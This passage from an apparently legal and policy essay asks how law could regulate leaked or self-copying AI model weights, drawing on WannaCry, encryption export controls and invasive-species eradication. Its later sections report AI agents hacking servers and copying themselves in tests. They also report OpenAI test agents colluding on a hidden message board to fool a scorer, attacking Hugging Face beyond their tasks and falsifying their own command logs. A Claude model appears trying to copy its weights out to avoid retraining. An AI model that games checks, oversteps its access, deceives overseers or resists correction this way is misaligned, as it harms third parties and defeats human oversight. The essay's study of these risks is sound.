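The closest digital precedent for a leak of closely guarded weights is probably the theft of a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA had developed the tool to exploit a flaw it found in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Four weeks later, on 12 May, criminals released WannaCry, a worm that used the tool to spread from machine to machine. WannaCry encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. International Business Times' *WannaCrypt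 Ransomware Windows Patch* reported that Microsoft's president compared the loss to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), the company had issued a patch on 14 March, almost two months before the attack. The patch protected newer machines that had installed it. After the outbreak, Microsoft offered free patches for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported.

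The digital agency of England's National Health Service sent out critical alerts about the patch two months before the WannaCry attack, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals followed its advice, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds*. The worm disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run hospitals and other services. They cancelled an estimated 19,000 or more appointments within a week, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, according to *NHS cyber attack* by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. All the affected organisations had the same weaknesses, which they could have fixed with simple steps.

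Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, largely halted the worm on its first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. In 2019 he pleaded guilty in the United States to earlier crimes involving malicious banking software. Prosecutors had charged him with conspiracy and with advertising an interception device, which illustrates how they can prosecute someone who makes such tools without an offence specific to making them. The judge sentenced him to time served.

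Criminal law has little effect on people whose own government protects them. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over WannaCry and several other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that he worked for a North Korean government front company, and puts the damage in more than 150 countries at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. He faced up to 25 years in prison on two conspiracy counts. Prosecutors charged two more North Koreans in 2021, but none of the three is known to have appeared in an American court.

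No victim is known to have recovered anything from the NSA either, and several rules would make such a claim very hard. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prohibit lawfully authorised intelligence work, and it allows suits only against whoever broke it. Another statute lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes decisions involving policy judgment, such as whether to keep a flaw secret, and claims that arise abroad. The second exclusion would probably be enough to defeat a suit by a British hospital. Neither exclusion protects a private AI developer, so WannaCry is a better guide to what would happen if a government lost weights than if a company did.

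Stolen weights may also stay dangerous for longer than a stolen exploit. The stolen tool did not work on machines that had installed the March patch. A capable model can search for new flaws, so one patch would not make a stolen copy harmless.

### Duties on internet providers and software makers

Worm writers are hard to trace, and those the police catch can rarely pay for the damage. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, therefore want internet service providers to share responsibility. (Eric Posner is the son of the judge who decided *Indiana Harbor*.) Providers control the gateways through which worms reach the public network, so they can block some worms and help identify the senders.

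Lichtman and Posner explain the economics with the example of a delivery driver who injures someone. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay, the law need not hold the employer liable too, because the two can divide the risk in their contract. If the driver has no money, the employer has too little reason to check the van or the driver. Holding the employer liable corrects this and raises the price of deliveries to reflect the accidents they cause. The same reasoning applies to worm writers and internet providers, except that the thousands of providers and users involved cannot easily contract with one another.

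Critics reply that providers would cut off any customer who looked risky, since one subscription earns them little. Lichtman and Posner accept that a subscriber also benefits merchants, friends and others online, but they would deal with this through a subsidy. Cities enforce hygiene rules on restaurants even though restaurants bring business to their neighbours. Another worry is that users would stop protecting themselves, so Lichtman and Posner would reduce what careless users can recover, much as courts do with careless pedestrians. They also accept that some harms are not worth policing. A telephone company could stop more crank calls by monitoring its customers, but it would invade their privacy and block many legitimate calls.

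Congress has not adopted the proposal to hold internet providers liable for worms. For weights, the nearest equivalents to internet providers are the sites that host models and the companies that rent out chips. A hosting site earns little from any one free model, so the threat of liability might lead it to remove many harmless ones. Chip rental companies are better placed to police misuse because they can identify their paying customers, and few people can run the largest models without them. Neither kind of company can control a small model that someone already has on a laptop.

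The European Union has put duties on software makers instead. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice.

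The company files its report with one national response team, which passes it to the teams in other EU countries where people can buy the product. The EU's cybersecurity agency normally receives it at the same time. The first team can delay sharing a report for good security reasons. This is sensible because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves as much as the NSA's tools did. The duties also cover products already on the market (Hogan Lovells, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Organisations that support open-source software without selling it have until 11 December 2027 (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

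These duties would help targets defend themselves against people who use AI to find and exploit flaws, but they would do less about the models themselves. The Act requires a company to report attacks on its product, but not crimes that people commit with it. A laboratory whose weights were stolen might not have to report the theft if it did not affect the security of a product the laboratory sold. Still, the Act gives lawmakers a working example of a 24-hour reporting deadline that a weights law might also impose, although it is too new to show how many companies will meet the deadline.

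### The comparison with encryption

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that model weights resemble encryption more than uranium centrifuges. Export controls work reasonably well on physical objects that officials can trace, but much less well on software. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, spread around the world anyway. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case, and relaxed most of the export rules in 2000.

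The comparison with encryption is strongest once a model is public. Before that, weights are easier to control than encryption was. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, while reproducing a leading model from a description takes a huge number of chips and a lot of money. The government's failure to control encryption also had large benefits, because encryption protects bank payments and private messages. A similar failure to control a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus might do far more harm.

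Disputes over encryption also produced the main free-speech argument against restricting software. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a mathematician's encryption code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained him from publishing it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

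Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because no person wrote the numbers and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Developers could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work. A court that accepted this might still uphold a narrow rule about dangerous abilities, as in the DVD case. A requirement to get permission before publishing would be the most vulnerable to challenge, since American courts are especially suspicious of restraints imposed in advance. A law against hacking with a model would hardly raise a free speech issue. This gives American legislators a legal reason to prefer punishing misuse, though the First Amendment does not bind other countries.

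### Moving control to the chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants open models to be regulated, but he argues that restricting them without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored copies. Poorer countries would suffer most, because few of them can train leading models themselves.

His weaker evidence is a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. It shows that some employees evade workplace bans, but it is little evidence that a ban on publishing dangerous weights would fail. He has stronger evidence in an experiment where researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Restricting open weights would not have prevented that, but OpenAI, unlike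 the developer of a published model, could still withdraw the training service.

Gomes proposes building controls into the chips that train and run models, starting with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, which would stop people from starting unauthorised copies. Chips would also have to prove regularly that they were following the rules, or lose some of their capabilities. Stolen weights would then be much less useful, because the thief would also need chips without these controls.

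Chips without such controls will be available for years, since nearly all those now in use lack them. Gomes also reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He acknowledges that a government could use remote controls to shut down its critics or favour particular companies, and would require several parties to approve any shutdown. The plan, in practice a containment rule for hardware, looks most promising for the largest models. It is weakest for the small models that worry him, because people can run them on ordinary computers.

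### Duties for whoever still has control

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, would divide responsibility among the people who make each decision. Developers would be responsible for testing a model and deciding to release it, and hosting sites for showing where a file came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

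Buytaert uses Drupal, the free website software he founded, as his example. The owner of a fraudulent site that runs on Drupal is responsible for it, but the Drupal project remains responsible for handling security flaws, which it keeps private until a fix is ready. He once favoured something like drug approval for software but now prefers the way governments regulate cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards and drivers need a licence.

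The Drupal example works less well for a dangerous model. A site owner installs an update because it protects the site, but someone using a model for crime has no reason to replace it with a safer version and can keep the old one forever.

Buytaert accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible and would let a government block a release in rare cases. The government would need clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, but he thought one eventually would. It may be very hard for a government acting alone to show that blocking a release would meaningfully reduce the danger while developers in other countries are only months behind.

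### Patches protect only those who install them

Protecting one target from a known attack can be much easier than protecting everybody. In 2001 a worm called CodeRed tried to overwhelm the White House website. Officials had advance warning and moved the site to a new internet address, while the worm kept attacking the old one. But de Villiers reports that one version of the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in 14 hours, even though Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw it used.

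A patch can protect people who have not installed it, but only if enough others have. Suppose each infected machine would infect ten others if nobody had the patch. If 80% of machines have it and the worm picks its targets at random, each infected machine infects two others on average, and the worm keeps spreading. If more than 90% have it, each infects fewer than one on average, and the outbreak dies out. In general, if each infected machine would infect *R* others without the patch, the outbreak dies out when the share of patched machines exceeds 1 − 1/*R*.

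Criminals who use a model to choose their victims can search for machines that lack a patch. If 95% of 10,000 hospitals have installed it, 500 remain exposed, and an automated attacker can try them all with little effort. The other hospitals' patching does little to protect those 500. Defenders can also use published models to find and repair flaws, but WannaCry showed how long a patch can go uninstalled. Governments could do more by checking that hospitals install patches and by paying to replace equipment too old to receive them.

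Some targets cannot be patched quickly. For a new virus, the equivalent of a patch is a vaccine or drug, which may take months to develop and longer to reach everyone. Punishing the culprit would not help the people who had already died. Defences against this kind of misuse would work only if they were ready before anyone published the weights.

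## Do model weights spread by themselves, or only when people copy them?

The four approaches rest partly on different assumptions about who does the copying. If people do all of it, published weights behave much like a leaked document. The number of copies grows only while somebody wants another one, and the law can deal with the people who want them. If a model can copy itself onto new machines and keep running there, it behaves more like an organism and can keep multiplying after everybody has lost interest in it.

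Organisms travel with human help too. Traders brought pythons to Florida and ships carried zebra mussels to the Great Lakes, but both then bred without help. Weights would be comparable if copies kept multiplying after people stopped making them. Nobody is known to have seen this outside a test. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that AI systems have already broken into other computers and out of a test environment, but treats a full escape as hypothetical.

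### The routes

| Route | Who does the copying | What moves | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the file | People | The original weights | 1.4 terabytes for Kimi K3 |
| Making a derivative model | People | Altered weights | Similar, or less if compressed |
| Self-copying of weights | An AI agent | The weights and the software that runs them | 119 gigabytes for one model in recent tests |
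| Self-copying of instructions | An AI agent | The text files that define the agent | 50 kilobytes |

People do almost all known copying of model weights, by sharing and altering files. Copies of an altered model keep its alterations, somewhat like inherited traits. But a person chooses each change and other people choose which versions to download, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild.

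Derivative models still matter for self-copying. Many models refuse to hack when asked, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) confirms that people can cheaply remove such refusals from open weights. Someone could therefore create a derivative model that no longer refuses to spread. The law could apply to that person without treating the model as an organism.

### Tests of self-copying

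Early tests separately measured the skills a model would need to spread by itself. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks from AISI, covers obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and keeping them running. The five models in the first round could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that lasted.

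Scores then rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. But even the leading models were still weak at installing copies and keeping them running. High scores on separate skills can also overstate how often a model would complete the whole process. If a model succeeds at each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four only 13% of the time. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could spread in real conditions or that it would try to do so.

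In 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a named server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. A harness is the software that lets a model run commands over many steps. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Weights | Runs refused | Working copy, when the model did not refuse |
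|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of the larger Qwen model instead. An agent built on one company's closed model could therefore spread another company's open one, which would complicate any rule that held a single developer responsible.

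Breaking in was easier than installing a copy. The larger Qwen model took full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but left a working copy in only 19%. Copies could also make further copies. Starting from servers that agents had set up, the same model succeeded in 9% of attempts at a second step and 6% at a third. In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction, the smaller Qwen model copied itself from Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Because this was one successful chain, it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

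Copies can multiply even at a low success rate, because an agent that fails can try elsewhere. If a copy attacks *n* machines before somebody stops it, and succeeds with probability *p* each time, it leaves *n* × *p* new copies on average. The number of copies grows if *n* × *p* exceeds one. At a 6% success rate, 17 attempts per copy are enough. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would leave time for at least 240 attempts.

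In practice *p* would be much lower than in these experiments. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and held login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Outside the experiments, an agent would also have to find servers with enough of the right chips, which Air and colleagues consider the main obstacle. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since built stronger models than those in the table.

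Another experiment suggests a way round the shortage of chips. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network, where machines with suitable chips could run the model for copies on machines without them. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies repeated them until one worked. In fifteen week-long trials on 33 machines, reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm spread to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations. It also used public security warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

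The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose, and patching or isolating machines would still block the worm's path. But the worm's ability to use new flaws probably matters more for the law than its ability to copy itself. Ordinary worms copy themselves too, but a patch for one flaw usually stops them. If a worm can switch to new flaws as people disclose them, defenders have to patch each one before the worm uses it. That makes the defenses used against ordinary worms less reliable and strengthens the case for controlling who can get the model.

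### Copies on cheap household devices

Self-copying models may eventually not need powerful servers. Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps for self-copying but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman forecast in October that small models would match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

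*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The connection the model used required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) cites critics who object that the tests did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. They have a point, because a self-replicating model has to do the difficult work on the hardware it captures.

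That hardware is also very slow. Anthropic linked 15 TV boxes, worth about $825 in all, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model on them at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token answer. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of copies on such hardware to take days to double, which would give officials more time to respond than if the copies ran on servers.

### Whether a model would try

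All these experiments measured what a model can do when somebody tells it to spread. There is much less evidence that a model would start by itself. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. They also note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by December 2025.

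For now, a self-copying model is most likely to start spreading because someone deliberately launches it. Under the rule from the *Morris* case, that person could be punished for unauthorised access even if they did not intend all the damage. But punishing them would not stop copies that were already running. To do that, officials would need the powers that invasive-species law gives them, which do not depend on finding anyone at fault.

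### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents for this work, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information.

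OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was the main one involved. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some found traces of others there.

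On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board in the store, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. They soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, but they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the flags would have worked. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the rest useful information.

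This effort led to the attack. The agents were looking for other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and unethical, but gave more weight to helping the group. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

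Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own commands. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests, though it could have missed more sophisticated cases.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day as METR's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR investigated neither matter. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

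Anthropic's models also compromised real systems during tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, but Anthropic's models had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

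The OpenAI agents did not copy their weights. Dean Ball points out in the newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026) that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut the agents down. More agents joined the board on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI had launched more of them. The agents gained access to a cloud computer that belonged to none of the companies involved in the test, but they used it to reach the internet more easily, not to relocate.

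The incident is therefore weak evidence that weights behave like organisms. A ban on possessing or publishing weights would not have prevented it, while better isolation of the test and stronger defences at Hugging Face might have. Those measures belong to the worm approach, although Porcaro uses the same incident to argue for strict liability. A plan did spread between agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined in.

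### Spread through small instruction files

An agent's aims and habits can be stored in text outside the weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one such agent from another. To reproduce, the agent has to get space on a server, copy its text files there and start a second instance. It doesn't need to copy the weights, because each instance sends its requests to a model that a company already hosts.

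Rules for guarding weights would hardly affect this. If outgoing traffic were limited to ten megabits per second, stealing Kimi K3's weights would take about two weeks, but sending these files would take 0.04 seconds.

But such agents depend on other people's services. A hosting company can close the server, a model provider can refuse the requests, and a bank can block payments. An agent may be able to get around a model provider's refusal by changing models. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reported that a testing lab had seen an agent change its own underlying model. If the agent can use an open-weight model on a machine it controls, no model provider can refuse it. Published weights would then be more like a habitat for many different agents than an invasive species.

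The text files also change as agents add to them. Versions that spread better would become more common without anyone planning it, and *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that they could then become much harder to stop. It still expects harm closer to that of computer viruses, such as fraud and spam, than to a catastrophe. The worm approach looks adequate for these agents at first, if hosts and model providers respond early.

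### Ball's argument and the cost of computing

Ball thinks that AI agents with no human owner are inevitable. Such agents would pay for their own computing and move between providers, so there would be no single place to switch them off. He compares their arrival to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) made a similar comparison after the Hugging Face attack.

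Ball argues that any capable agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect its money, its computing power and copies of itself, because losing them would make the goal harder to achieve. Training may make one company's agents less inclined to protect these things, but nobody can impose that training on every developer in the world. Ball has also met several people, some of them wealthy, who told him they want to release such agents deliberately.

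This makes an eventual release likely but does not show that the agents would establish themselves. Most introduced species do not, and the first self-funded agents might run out of money. Ball himself identifies the cost of computing as the only limit built into the technology.

The prices in Air and colleagues give a rough idea of that limit. Renting the single chip that ran their smaller Qwen model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $36 a day at the midpoint. Suppose an agent earns $40 a day and needs one day's rent in advance to start a copy. It saves $4 a day, so it can afford a copy every nine days. As more agents compete for the same work, their earnings fall, and growth stops when each earns only $36 a day. A million agents would then need to earn about $13 billion a year in total to cover their rent.

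Having to pay for computing limits an agent's spread less if the agent can steal it. When an agent runs on a hijacked machine, the owner pays, so the number of copies depends on how many suitable machines the agent can break into. Chip rental companies and banks are best placed to restrain agents that pay for their own computing, but agents that hijack machines call for the same defences as worms.

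Ball's comparison comes from ecology, but he does not want a ban like those in invasive-species law. He fears that a ban would push agents into crime, as prohibition did with the drug trade. He would instead give agents permanent identity numbers and shut criminal ones out of the legitimate economy. He also says that restricting open weights would not solve the problem, and that people may need more open models to defend themselves. But even if somebody will eventually release such an agent, delaying the release is still useful if it leaves time to prepare, just as border inspectors check cargo for pests that will probably arrive one day. It also matters how many agents there are and how capable they are.

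### What would settle the question

Lawmakers need to know whether each running copy would, on average, produce more than one other before something stopped it. Only copies made on machines that nobody had prepared, without a person starting or paying for them, should count. Researchers could get closer to an answer by putting the newest models into a closed network with ordinary defences, human defenders and few suitable chips, then counting how many new copies each one makes. If the average stayed below one, an outbreak would die out unless people kept restarting it, and the worm approach would probably be enough. If it rose above one, the case for controlling the first release would be much stronger. A regulator could apply the stricter rules only to models that averaged more than one.

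Outside the laboratory, the decisive evidence that model weights spread by themselves would be a family of copies that kept growing for several generations after the person who launched it stopped helping. If it also kept growing after defenders fixed the flaws it first used, it would resemble a pest that has evolved resistance, and patching alone would not contain it. Failing to find such a family would be much weaker evidence that weights don't spread this way, because an agent that does no visible harm looks like any other program on a rented server.

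## Can escaped copies be found and removed?

A rapid response has to find nearly every copy while there are still few. Otherwise, as in the weekly doubling example, the remaining copies soon replace the ones removed. Officials have tried this for decades with weeds, snakes and malicious software, with mixed results. Efforts to remove leaked weights are more recent and have gone much worse.

### Small infestations and large ones

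The best-known figures come from the California agriculture department's campaigns against 53 infestations of 18 weed species. The ecologist Marcel Rejmánek and the department's Michael Pitcairn published the results in 2002. Success depended heavily on how much land the weed had spread over.

| Area of the infestation | Share eradicated |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% |
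| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% |
| Over 1,000 hectares | Eradication unlikely |

The first three rows follow a 2007 summary of Panetta and Timmins (2004) by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO). The summary and the paper are both titled *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*. The last row comes from the paper itself. Crews were still treating some of the infestations counted as failures, so the final results may be a little better.

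Panetta and Timmins measure an infestation by the area that people have to search on return visits, which can be far larger than the area the weed covers. They estimate the effort of eradication as

*A* × (*L* + *D* + *B* + *C*),

where *A* is the area to search. The other letters are scores for how many sites there are and how hard they are to reach (*L*), how hard the weed is to spot (*D*), how it reproduces (*B*) and how much treatment it takes to kill (*C*). Because the area multiplies everything else, ten times the ground means ten times the effort, even for a weed that is easy to see and kill.

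The chance of finding every plant falls quickly as their number grows. If searchers have a 99% chance of finding each plant, they have a 90% chance of finding all of ten, a 37% chance of finding all of a hundred, and about a one in 23,000 chance of finding all of a thousand. Weed crews can improve these odds by returning every year, since the plants stay where they are. Repeat searches help less with model weights, because somebody can copy a file again between searches.

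Later evidence on eradication is no more encouraging. In a worldwide sample of 173 campaigns against 94 species, published in 2012, about half succeeded. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* finds that eradicating weeds is harder than earlier work had acknowledged. It lists preventing reintroduction as the most important condition for success, followed by the size of the infestation and how long the seeds live. Model weights do badly on all three because people can upload a removed model again from anywhere, a very large number of people hold copies of popular models, and a copy on a stored disk, like a seed in the soil, cannot be detected until somebody uses it.

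A pest can sometimes be eradicated even from a large area. British trappers had eradicated the coypu, a South American rodent, from about 19,000 square kilometres of eastern England by 1989. It helped that coypus are big, breed slowly compared with insects or weeds, and walk into baited cages. The government also gave the trappers a reason to catch the last animal by promising them a bonus of up to three times their annual salary if they finished by a deadline.

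### A seaweed in California and a snake in Florida

In June 2000 divers checking eelgrass in a lagoon near San Diego found *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a fast-growing aquarium seaweed. Biologists knew how far it could spread, because a patch of about one square metre off Monaco in 1984 had grown to cover thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean seabed. Treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Divers covered each patch with a weighted plastic sheet and put chlorine underneath. They treated a second infestation, in ponds connected to Huntington Harbour, similarly.

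The seaweed in the lagoon covered about 0.13 hectares, but its patches were scattered over 42 hectares, so the divers had to search more than 300 times the area they treated. They found the last plants in 2002 and kept searching until 2006, when officials declared both sites clear. The campaign cost around $7 million. Attempts to eradicate an infestation that widespread usually fail. This one probably succeeded because a contractor with trained divers was already working in the lagoon, funding arrived quickly, and nobody there wanted to keep the seaweed.

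Florida's Burmese pythons had a head start of at least 15 years. By 2012, agencies had spent more than $6 million on them, nearly as much as the whole *Caulerpa* campaign, without coming close to eradication. A 2023 review led by Jacquelyn Guzy of the US Geological Survey estimated that searchers have less than a 1% chance of spotting a python that is in the area they search, and concluded that existing methods cannot eradicate pythons across the region.

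Florida's bounties have removed many snakes but have not changed that conclusion. In the ten-day public hunt of 2025, more than 900 people caught a record 294 pythons, and the winner caught 60 and received $10,000. Four large clutches contain more than 294 eggs. Hunters also earn money for catching snakes where they are easy to find, mostly along roads and canal banks, while the coypu bonus rewarded trappers for eradicating the animal. A government that hired people to hunt for leaked weights would do better to offer a bonus like the coypu one, although it could not easily tell when the last copy was gone.

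### When people want the hazard to spread

New Zealand's farmers had fought rabbits for more than a century when they asked the government to import a virus that is lethal to rabbits. The virus had escaped from trials on an Australian island in 1995 and killed huge numbers of rabbits on the mainland. In July 1997 New Zealand officials refused the request. By late August somebody had smuggled the virus in anyway, and dead rabbits turned up near Cromwell, in the South Island.

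Farmers then made more of the virus themselves by putting the organs of infected rabbits through kitchen blenders, and spread the mixture on carrots and oats. Officials tried to contain the virus but soon gave up, because farmers were carrying it to new places faster than anyone could respond. Within weeks the government made regulations that allowed farmers to use it. Some of the home-made bait probably contained virus too weak to kill, which left the surviving rabbits immune.

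New Zealand had some of the world's strictest rules against new organisms, and the sea as a natural border, but the rules failed within two months of the refusal. A published model is closer to this virus than to *Caulerpa*, since the people who hold it want it and will help it spread. Once a hazard has spread this way, a government may find it more useful to regulate its use, as New Zealand did, than to keep banning it. But legalising a hazard after an illegal release also rewards the people who broke the law, and may encourage others to do the same.

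### Powers to enter and destroy

Removing a pest from private land requires legal authority as well as labour. The leading American case is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Cedar rust is a fungus that alternates between red cedars and apple trees but seriously harms only the apples, so Virginia let its state entomologist order the destruction of cedars near orchards. The Supreme Court upheld the law even though the owner received nothing for the value of his trees. It reasoned that a state may sacrifice one kind of property to save another that it considers more valuable to the public.

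The dispute since then has been mostly about who pays. Sagoff (2009), in *Who Is the Invader?*, argues that an authority may destroy plants on private land only to protect a compelling public interest, such as Virginia's apples or Florida's citrus, and only if it bears all the costs and compensates the owner. He notes that the Virginia law had created a fund, financed by a tax on apple growers, for owners of especially valuable cedars. He cites the economist William Fischel, who concludes that moral hazard defeated the payments. Moral hazard means that the prospect of payment changes behaviour, here perhaps by giving people a reason to keep cedars near orchards.

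The Environmental Law Institute takes nearly the opposite view. Its model statute would require landowners to control or eradicate listed species themselves. The institute has also praised Michigan for treating every plant pest as a public nuisance, partly because this helps the state avoid paying compensation. Sagoff replies that some listed species do little harm. He cites several studies that found no good evidence that purple loosestrife, a common target, drives out other plants.

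Florida's campaign against citrus canker, a bacterial disease, shows how expensive an unpopular power can be. The state destroyed healthy trees within 1,900 feet of any infected one, including those in people's gardens. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the law in 2004. Then hurricanes spread the bacteria far beyond the treated areas, and the federal government abandoned eradication in January 2006. Homeowners' lawsuits over the value of their trees continued for more than a decade.

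An inspector can see a cedar standing in the open, but finding weights would mean searching disks in homes and offices, most of which hold nothing unlawful. An American judge would normally want a reason to suspect each place before allowing a search. Such searches are feasible when a thief has passed a file to a few known contacts, but not when a million people have downloaded it.

Compensation is also harder to design for weights. A company that has built a product on a banned model could lose far more than the price of a tree, so requiring deletion without compensation would give it a strong reason to hide a copy. But a company could also take cash and still hide one. Offering free access to a safer model of similar quality might work better, because honest holders would have less need for the old one.

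### Deleting malware from other people's machines

The closest thing to a digital power to enter and destroy is a kind of search warrant. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single judge in a hacking investigation to authorise remote access to computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, if the computers are in five or more federal court districts.

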